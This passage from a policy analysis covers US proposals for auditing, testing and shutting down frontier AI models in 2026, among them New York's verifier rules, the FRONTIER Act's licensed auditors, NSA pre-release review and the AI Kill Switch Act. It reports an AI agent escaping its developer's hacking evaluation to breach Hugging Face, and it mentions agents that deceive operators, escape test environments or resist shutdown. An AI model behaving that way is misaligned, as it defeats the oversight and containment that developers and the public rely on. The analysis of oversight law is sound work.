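The developer would choose and pay the verifier, though the fee could not depend on the findings. Until 2029 the developer could hire anyone, as long as neither party had a financial stake in the other. From then on it could hire only a verifier accredited by the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The office could bar a verifier's employees from working for a developer for some time afterwards.

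The verifier would see everything the developer had filed with the office, unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, and any other materials reasonably necessary for the assessment. By 1 July 2028 the office would have to set how much access verifiers need. It might decide that a verifier has to use the model to find out whether the developer tested it properly. But the verifier's task would still be to check compliance, so the office would struggle to justify tests unrelated to the framework.

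The office and the Attorney General could inspect the full report on request. The public would get a summary within 60 days but could not obtain the full report through a records request. A developer that broke these rules would risk the RAISE Act's existing penalties.

### The federal draft of June 2026

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft relied on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the government licenses to assess developers' risk controls.

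The draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers would have to hire an IVO every six months and give it full access to their records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The IVO would audit the developer's compliance with the law and assess whether its precautions were adequate. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

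The draft would have given CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years. It would have required developers to open their systems to private auditors, the IVOs, whose reports CAISI would have analysed. CAISI's own assessments of AI systems would still have relied on public or voluntarily provided information, and its testers would have needed developers' consent for access.

Much of the opposition concerned preemption. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Hendrix (2026) explained in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Critics of this provision included the consumer group Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".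 Two technology trade associations supported the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. They introduced the frontier safety provisions on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, joined them and pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, a release from Trahan's office.

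### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds two size tiers. Both count the revenue and AI spending of a developer and its affiliates over the previous three years:

- A *large frontier developer* has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A *very large frontier developer* has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

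Each tier would have all the duties of the tier below it. Frontier developers of any size would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and pay for an annual compliance audit. Only very large developers would need an IVO.

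The spending test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, as its supporters intended. It would also exempt a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply from both audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if training became cheaper, the Under Secretary could not extend the audits to smaller developers.

The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has no equivalent.

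### Auditing compliance and assessing adequacy

The FRONTIER Act separates two questions that the June draft had combined in one review. The annual compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed its framework, while the IVO assesses whether the framework and the developer's other measures against catastrophic risk are good enough.

Suppose a framework commits a developer to two days of testing each new model for hacking skills. A compliance auditor would check that this testing took place. An IVO could report that two days is far too short, that the testers failed to try obvious ways around the safeguards, or that the company ignored a worrying result.

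An IVO would judge a model by the bill's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means precautions adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing a small chance of mass casualties against faster drug research, for example, takes more than technical skill, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The Under Secretary could reduce such disagreements by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

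| | New York A. 11636 | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire the auditor | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? |
| Who chooses | Developer; only accredited verifiers from 2029 | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
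| Frequency | Annual | Annual | At least every six months |
| What officials receive | Full report on request | Redacted report, and probably a full copy | Full report; supporting materials on request |

The bill is unclear about what officials would get from a compliance audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General a redacted report. Another requires any developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version, and this requirement seems to cover the published audit report.

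### What an IVO could see and report

A very large developer would have to give its IVO "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording. The assessment would cover both the models the company releases and those it uses only internally.

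The developer could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access, so officials would know if a developer had kept it away from a system.

Each assessment would follow a fixed timetable:

1. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
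2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a redacted version of the report.

Sending the report to both recipients at once prevents the developer from negotiating the wording before officials see it. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also demand the supporting materials, which would probably include test results. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give officials no express right to see these materials.

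A developer that refused access or failed to hire an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order it to comply. A year of refusal could cost $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the $5 billion revenue threshold, but a small expense for the richest developers.

The bill lists no penalty for failing to make the corrections. A developer that told the IVO it intended to do very little would meet its duty to reply, even if the IVO called the reply inadequate. The published report might embarrass the company, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment. The Under Secretary might also try to require corrections by regulation, but the bill gives only vague authority for this.

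### Referral and emergency orders

An IVO that concludes that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

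A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it could challenge a provisional order there only on constitutional grounds. Each violation of either kind of order would cost up to $10 million per day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

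The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, a model that is dangerous today poses a "present" risk even if no attack is expected. A court would probably read "imminent" to require more, but a Secretary who wanted to act early could argue for the literal reading.

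Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official restricted its model for that reason in any other way. This rule looks like a response to the June export controls on Anthropic's models, but it might not have prevented them. Lutnick's letter based the controls on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and the government could argue that this was a different reason.

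### Preemption in the July bill

The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer kinds of state law than the June draft, but its limits on states would have no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the June draft would also have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarking AI content. The FRONTIER Act probably would not, because the obligations it lists concern only catastrophic risk.

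Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause, although the word "new" could be read as sparing state laws already in force. The list also covers any requirement that a developer give outsiders access to a model, its weights or its training data so they can assess catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not replace the federal scheme with a stricter one that let its own testers examine a model.

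Preemption would apply on enactment because the bill sets no later date for it, but the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. During that year, California might be unable to enforce SB 53, and the largest developers would have no federal framework to follow. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready. Its comments appear in *What They're Saying*, a collection of mostly favorable reactions compiled by Trahan's office.

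The July bill dropped the June draft's protections for employees who report wrongdoing. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, pointed out that employees could still report an incident to the Under Secretary but could lose their jobs for it. The omission matters for audits because employees can tell auditors which records to ask for.

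### Trahan's revisions of 19 November

After Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The main changes are:

- *Access.* Evaluators would have guaranteed access.
- *Assignment.* The government would assign evaluators to developers, which under the July bill hire their own.
- *Corrections.* Officials could order a developer to fix a problem.
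- *Preemption.* The bill would set a federal floor, so state laws that protect the public more strongly would survive.

Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, noted that Trahan also planned to expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

The revision had no public text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Readers cannot tell from a summary what "access" includes or how large a penalty would be. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. In September he had hoped for a committee hearing on the July bill in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Like the Evaluation Act, H.R. 9925 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

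The change to preemption may make a bipartisan agreement harder. Technology companies want a single set of national rules, and a federal floor would still leave them with different duties in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. There is less disagreement about audits themselves. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that third-party auditing already had support from both large developers and safety advocates.

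### Would an assigned evaluator amount to compelled testing?

The July bill comes close to requiring model testing. It gives an IVO access to the developer's "systems", and an applicant for a licence must tell the Under Secretary which benchmarks and methods it will use. Requiring a plan for measuring a model's dangers would make little sense if the IVO could not use the model.

However, compelled testing requires a tester chosen by the government, and the developer would choose its own IVO. A licence shows only that the IVO has met general standards. The Under Secretary could require a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and might try to send in a second IVO to repeat a doubtful test, because the clause refers to "a licensed IVO", which need not be the one the developer hired. The developer could reply that the bill obliges it to hire one IVO and gives officials no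 power to pick another.

Trahan's revision would settle that dispute. If the government assigned the evaluator and the evaluator could run its own tests on the model, developers would be subject to compelled testing even though the testers worked for a private organisation, because developers could neither refuse the testers nor replace them.

The revision would be inadequate if "guaranteed access" meant only documents, interviews and the developer's own test results, because evaluators could not repeat the tests they criticised. The text would also have to let evaluators use a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which developers often supply to CAISI by agreement.

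Even full access would not guarantee testing before release. Under the July bill, assessments follow a cycle of up to six months, and a developer can launch a model without waiting for one. A company could release a model in February and receive the IVO's first report on it in June. The bill also covers internal deployment, so the IVO might already know the model from the company's own use of it, but the bill does not require a test at that stage either. Unless Trahan's revision adds a deadline tied to release, it could require developers to have their models tested but still let them deploy those models first.

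### The case for licensed verifiers

Supporters of private verification think officials cannot write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with AI. Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, prefers to fix a public goal and have competing verifiers improve their methods for meeting it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that third-party evaluation would build capacity outside the executive branch and give insight into how developers use their models internally.

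The licence rules give IVOs a reason to be strict and to put their doubts in writing. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

The FRONTIER Act protects IVOs from almost every other consequence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few organisations might be willing to assess a model that could cause a billion dollars of damage. But a merely careless IVO would have little to lose except its licence, which it might lose only after the harm had occurred.

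### Conflicts of interest, capacity and secrets

IVOs would depend on the companies they judge. Few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so an IVO might have only one or two clients, and losing one could put it out of business. No rule would stop a developer from looking for the most lenient IVO. The bill itself bars compliance auditors from financial ties and payments that depend on the result, but it leaves conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary, who must also find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry.

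If the government assigned IVOs, developers could no longer choose their own, which would remove the most obvious source of pressure. Developers' payments would still be a source of pressure unless the government also set or collected the fee. Officials could still favour an IVO for political reasons, so the rules for assigning one would need to be public.

The second difficulty is finding enough qualified people. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so if nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and issued a licence immediately afterwards, a developer that used the whole year to hire an IVO might not receive a report until about two years after enactment. The bill orders annual studies of whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are,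 which suggests that its sponsors were unsure of both.

The licensing office could have similar problems. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the Under Secretary's post. The office would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, yet the bill provides no funding apart from registration fees, which may cover only the cost of registration. The June draft's $300 million for CAISI would have been a more realistic starting point. With too few experts, the office would have to rely largely on the IVOs' work without checking it.

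Some tests for nuclear risks depend on classified information, and an IVO's staff would need security clearances to run them. The FRONTIER Act has no provision for granting clearances. An IVO could subcontract that part of the assessment to an organisation with cleared staff, but the bill does not require the Energy Department or any other agency to share its tests. An IVO with full access to a model might therefore still lack the knowledge to judge its answers on nuclear risks.

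## Federal proposals to compel testing or stop releases, July to December 2026

Some members of Congress doubted that private verifiers would be enough and wanted federal officials to test models themselves, or at least have the power to stop them. An attack in July 2026 strengthened their case. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous AI agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A law that applied only when a company offered a model to customers might therefore not have covered it.

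Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let officials shut AI systems down. OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act with new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill that would give officials the most access to models followed in the autumn.

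### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. This is compelled testing, the sixth of the six levels of access.

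The Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other designated officials. MeriTalk's account gives no compute or revenue threshold. Neither does New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, which refers only to the most powerful models. If the regulations define which models are covered, the department could update the definition as the technology changes, without waiting for Congress. However, developers would not know whether the law covered them until the department finished the regulations, and it never finalized its last proposed rule on frontier models, the reporting rule of September 2024.

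Developers would have to give the NSA:

- access to the model, which New Jersey 101.5 calls "full access"
- information about how they trained it
- information about their own safety tests
- their plans for deploying it.

The term "full access", like "access" in Executive Order 14409, does not specify whether officials would get the weights or a version without safeguards. The Commerce Department would need to settle this, because it affects the quality of the tests and the risk of theft. The deployment plans would help officials judge how serious a fault was, since a hacking tool supplied to ten banks is less dangerous than one anyone can buy.

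The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Neither account mentions nuclear weapons, for which the Energy Department has its own tests, or a model's tendency to deceive its developers or escape their control. The bill would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it requires a review only when a developer wants to deploy a model.

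The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could extend the review once, by another 30 days. Release would then generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The Romney bill of 2024 had no government testers, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would not make release depend on the test results.

A recommendation under Gottheimer's bill would therefore work much like an order. A developer might be able to block certain requests within days if the NSA asked, but removing a capability altogether might take months of retraining or prove impossible, so asking for that would have the same effect as a ban. The press accounts mention no standard for how much danger is too much, no appeal, and no penalty for a developer that ignores the review.

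A developer could release its model if the government did not complete the review on time. Unlike the Evaluation Act, this protects companies from an indefinite wait. But a dangerous model could reach the public because the testers were too busy to finish reviewing it. A developer might also benefit from answering the NSA's questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the deadline while officials waited for a reply.

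### A calendar for one model

The dates below are calculated as if the bill were law, the regulations were in force, and the 30 days started when the NSA received the model and the required information. That starting point is an assumption, because the accounts of the bill do not specify when the period starts.

| Date | What happens | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer gives the NSA the model and the required information | Release must wait |
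| 31 March | The NSA sees signs that the model can plan attacks on power grids, and extends the review | Release must wait up to 30 more days |
| 24 April | The NSA finishes and recommends stronger safeguards | Release depends on adding them |
| 15 May | The developer has added the safeguards | Release |
| 1 August | The developer submits a version with further training in programming | The new version must wait if the change is "substantial" |
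| 31 August, or 30 September with an extension | The second review ends | The new version can go out after any recommended changes |

The first release comes 75 days after the developer submitted the model. The 60-day limit covers the review but not the time a developer needs to carry out the recommendations. If the NSA had missed its 30 April deadline, the developer could have released the model immediately afterwards, without the stronger safeguards.

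The second review depends heavily on how a substantial modification is defined. SB 1047 measured fine-tuning by computing power, which is easy to check, but a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves. A definition based on capabilities would catch more of the dangerous changes, but developers would be less certain when they had to submit a model and might update their products less often to avoid that uncertainty.

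Suppose that in June an outside researcher finds a way around the released model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. This would not trigger a review, because the developer has not changed anything. If the developer then built a stronger safeguard and the regulations treated it as a substantial modification, the fix might have to wait for NSA review. An exemption for urgent security fixes would prevent this delay.

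### The case for government testers

Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, Gottheimer welcomed it as a step in the right direction but said its purely voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In the same statement, he acknowledged that "good actors" had cooperated with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but he did not trust that this would always be the norm.

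Gottheimer also wanted officials to test models themselves, not only receive the results. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he said the government should decide whether to approve a model or demand changes before release. MeriTalk reported that in November he argued that outside testing organisations could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

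The point about clearances is persuasive for weapons tests that rely on secret information, but weaker for hacking, where outsiders have found important faults without access to secrets. Events in 2026 also give only limited support to the claim that voluntary access fails, because officials apparently tested Fable 5 before its release and still missed the method that Amazon's researchers discovered. A legal duty would matter most if a developer refused access, or cooperated only until a test threatened an important launch.

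In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a private alternative in which all leading AI companies would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to monitor their safety practices. Anthropic planned to provide desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman quickly made the same commitment for OpenAI, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Evaluators who worked inside a company all year could watch internal tests that a pre-release review would miss, including the kind that led to the Hugging Face attack. But companies would admit the evaluators voluntarily, and access alone would not give them the power to delay a release.

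### Delay, secrecy and capacity

A delay of two months or more could be expensive for a company whose competitors release new models several times a year. In the worst case, a foreign company would publish an equally capable model while a developer waited for the NSA. US officials would struggle to enforce the review against a company in China that releases its weights online. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open models off government devices but would not affect private customers.

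Gottheimer answered that his testing bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". A developer could reduce the delay by submitting its model while preparing the launch, and the deadline sets the latest date the review can end. The informal alternative can also be slow. In 2026, GPT-5.6 spent about two weeks in limited release at the government's request, and export controls restricted Fable 5 for 18 days. No timetable was published in either case.

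Secrecy is harder to avoid when an intelligence agency runs the tests. The White House's unpublished framework had already drawn criticism for secrecy. If the NSA classified its findings, a developer might need staff with clearances to learn why it had to change its model, and the public could not judge whether the agency treated competitors alike. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, partly by breaking into computer systems, so it could have its own uses for a model that finds software flaws. Executive Order 14409 requires the government to accept appropriate limits on its use of models that companies share. A compulsory system would need such limits even more, because a developer could not protect itself by withholding the model.

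The NSA could probably manage the number of reviews. Five developers each submitting four models or major updates a year would give it about two reviews at a time if each took 30 days, and just over three if each took 60. Finding staff could be harder, because reviewers need to understand both AI and weapons, and AI companies can pay such people more.

The government's existing testing centre, CAISI, has had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall left the post after three months, and the director of NIST took over temporarily, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal workers to enforce it, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was "just words on paper". His criticism applies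 more strongly to Gottheimer's bill, under which a shortage of testers could let models through unreviewed.

In November, Gottheimer asked for more money for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend their systems. Senate appropriators had proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, roughly $77 million more than the year before. Their proposal included at least $5 million for AI-assisted security tests of civilian agencies' systems, but neither it nor Gottheimer's request would pay the NSA to examine frontier models.

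### The Senate draft

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would let the government block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms from a Reuters report, whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

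The draft would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

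They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An official who can block a model but cannot test it must rely on the developer's own results or wait for problems to appear after release. If the developer challenged a decision in court, the government would have to defend it with evidence that came mostly from the developer.

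### The Cantwell principles and two proposals called the SAFE AI Act

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, took no part in those talks. On 7 October she published a six-point framework without legislative text. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open ones, and the models would have to undergo "continuous" testing by the government and third parties. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Systems that had dangerous capabilities, or that could improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls, would receive closer review.

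Continuous testing would let testers return to a model when someone discovered a new way to misuse it, which a single review before release would not. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be able to test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Dividing the work this way is more practical than giving every test to one agency, though officials would need a way to combine the results.

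Cantwell's framework is a clear change from the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, which she co-sponsored earlier and which keeps federal testing voluntary. The framework leaves open what the penalties would be and whether a bad test result would stop a release. The aide said the penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that the sponsors would work them out as they turned the principles into one or more bills.

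On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act, which Lau and colleagues listed among the month's developments. Because it is only an outline, the proposal places no duty on developers.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had used the same name for a different proposal in July. His version would create a NIST-led process to test and verify models and would ban software meant to bypass AI safety controls, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The ban would need an exemption for red-team testers, who use such methods to check whether safeguards work.

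### Shutdown powers without access

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, covers systems already in use. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. SB 1047 contained a similar requirement. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days. After consulting intelligence officials and the Commerce Department, Homeland Security could require a company to slow or shut down its system. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for a company that defied an emergency order.

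Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill describes no right for officials to use a model, inspect its weights or repeat a developer's tests. Officials would receive incident reports, the second level of access, and would have a separate power to stop a system. The bill would give an official who suspected that a model could help someone make a pathogen no way to check. A company could comply fully by building a reliable off switch, without measuring what its model could do.

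The bill would apply only if the computing used to train a system cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that offers the system to others only if the company also had at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model on the day of its release, because the model would have had no sales the year before. A court or the department might avoid that result by treating successive versions of a product as one system.

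The bill might also not cover the kind of attack that helped bring it attention. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The government could argue that the incident moved outside the test once the agent reached another company's systems, but OpenAI could reply that it had not offered the model to anyone.

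In September, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much broader restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until the government set up a federal agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Someone would have to test a model to find out whether it met that definition, although the bill is not a testing law.

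### Status in early December and the next Congress

| Proposal | Status | Who would test | What could be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Pending before two House committees | NSA | Release, until the developer carries out NSA recommendations |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in the autumn, with no published text | Undecided | Release of models judged unsafe |
| Cantwell principles | Principles, with no bill text | Government and third parties | Undecided |
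| SAFE AI Act (House) | Outline | No bill text | No bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Pending before the House Homeland Security Committee | Nobody | Use of a system after an incident |

Both pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that Congress could pass his bill before then. Gottheimer and Moran introduced another bill, the RSI Safety Act, in late November. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, they promised to give the government "needed answers" about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones.

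In the November elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. From January they will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats and is drafting what he calls a "strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" that would leave stricter state laws in place. Cantwell could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations.

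The new majorities can also obtain information without passing a law. House and Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, and Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. A committee could subpoena the results of a test that a company had already run, but it could not readily make the company run a new test or give federal testers access to its models.

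Legislation still needs President Trump's signature or a vote to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. To reach those totals, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a bill Trump was willing to sign would usually still need four Republicans there. Trump rejected mandatory preclearance for new models in his June order, so he may well veto Gottheimer's bill.

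Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special House panel on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had not ruled one out, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Bipartisan bills have the best chance of surviving a veto threat, though their Republican sponsors may not accept every Democratic change, as Obernolte's reluctance over the revised FRONTIER Act shows.

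Congress could also attach a testing requirement to a larger bill that the president wanted to sign. In November, supporters of stricter controls on AI chip exports were trying to attach those controls to the annual defence authorisation bill.

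## Why most instruments stop short of compelled testing

As of early December 2026, no US law gave officials a right to test a frontier model. The two pending bills that would create that right, the Evaluation Act and Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, had not moved beyond referral to committee. The six main explanations are legal limits, a shortage of government testers, immature science, industry opposition combined with fear of losing to China, federal pressure on the states, and the belief that voluntary cooperation was enough.

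### What the bills lost in drafting

The best evidence comes from provisions that sponsors wrote and then removed or narrowed, because somebody usually gave a reason.

| Instrument | Provision removed or narrowed | Reason given | Other likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 | New state office to oversee developers | "Excessive institutional overhead" | Anthropic's request to abolish the office |
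| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Annual third-party audits | Cost and effectiveness | Industry lobbying |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Third-party audits from 2030 | "To address opposition concerns" | None needed |
| RAISE Act amendments, March 2026 | Officials' right to the full safety protocol | Lack of "adequate specificity" in the bill as a whole | Wish to match California; federal pressure |
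| Tennessee SB 2171, April 2026 | Duties on frontier developers as such | White House suggestion | None needed |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | At least 90 days of voluntary access, cut to 30 at most | None in the order | Disputes within the administration |

None of these instruments began with a government right to test models. The June 2024 version of SB 1047 came closest, requiring a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The table therefore shows why weaker checks disappeared. Legislators who met resistance over audits had an obvious reason not to propose compulsory government tests, but this is an inference, since they did not explain their choice.

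### Legal limits

If legal limits were the main obstacle to compelled testing, presidents would avoid compulsion and Congress, which can create new powers, would use it more freely. Presidents' actions fit this prediction well. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act to demand reports, but whether the act also allows the government to require tests is doubtful. Trump would have needed a statute to make his June 2026 review compulsory.

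Congress has much more authority to compel testing. It already regulates the safety of many products sold across state lines. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI with cars, which federal researchers crash into walls with test dummies inside before publishing the data and setting national standards. The Constitution would affect how Congress wrote an AI testing law, as three court decisions illustrate.

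- *Searches.* In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotel owners show their guest registers to the police on demand. The owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. A testing law could avoid much of the problem by letting a developer contest a demand first. The Evaluation Act has no such step, though its sponsors could add one in a paragraph.
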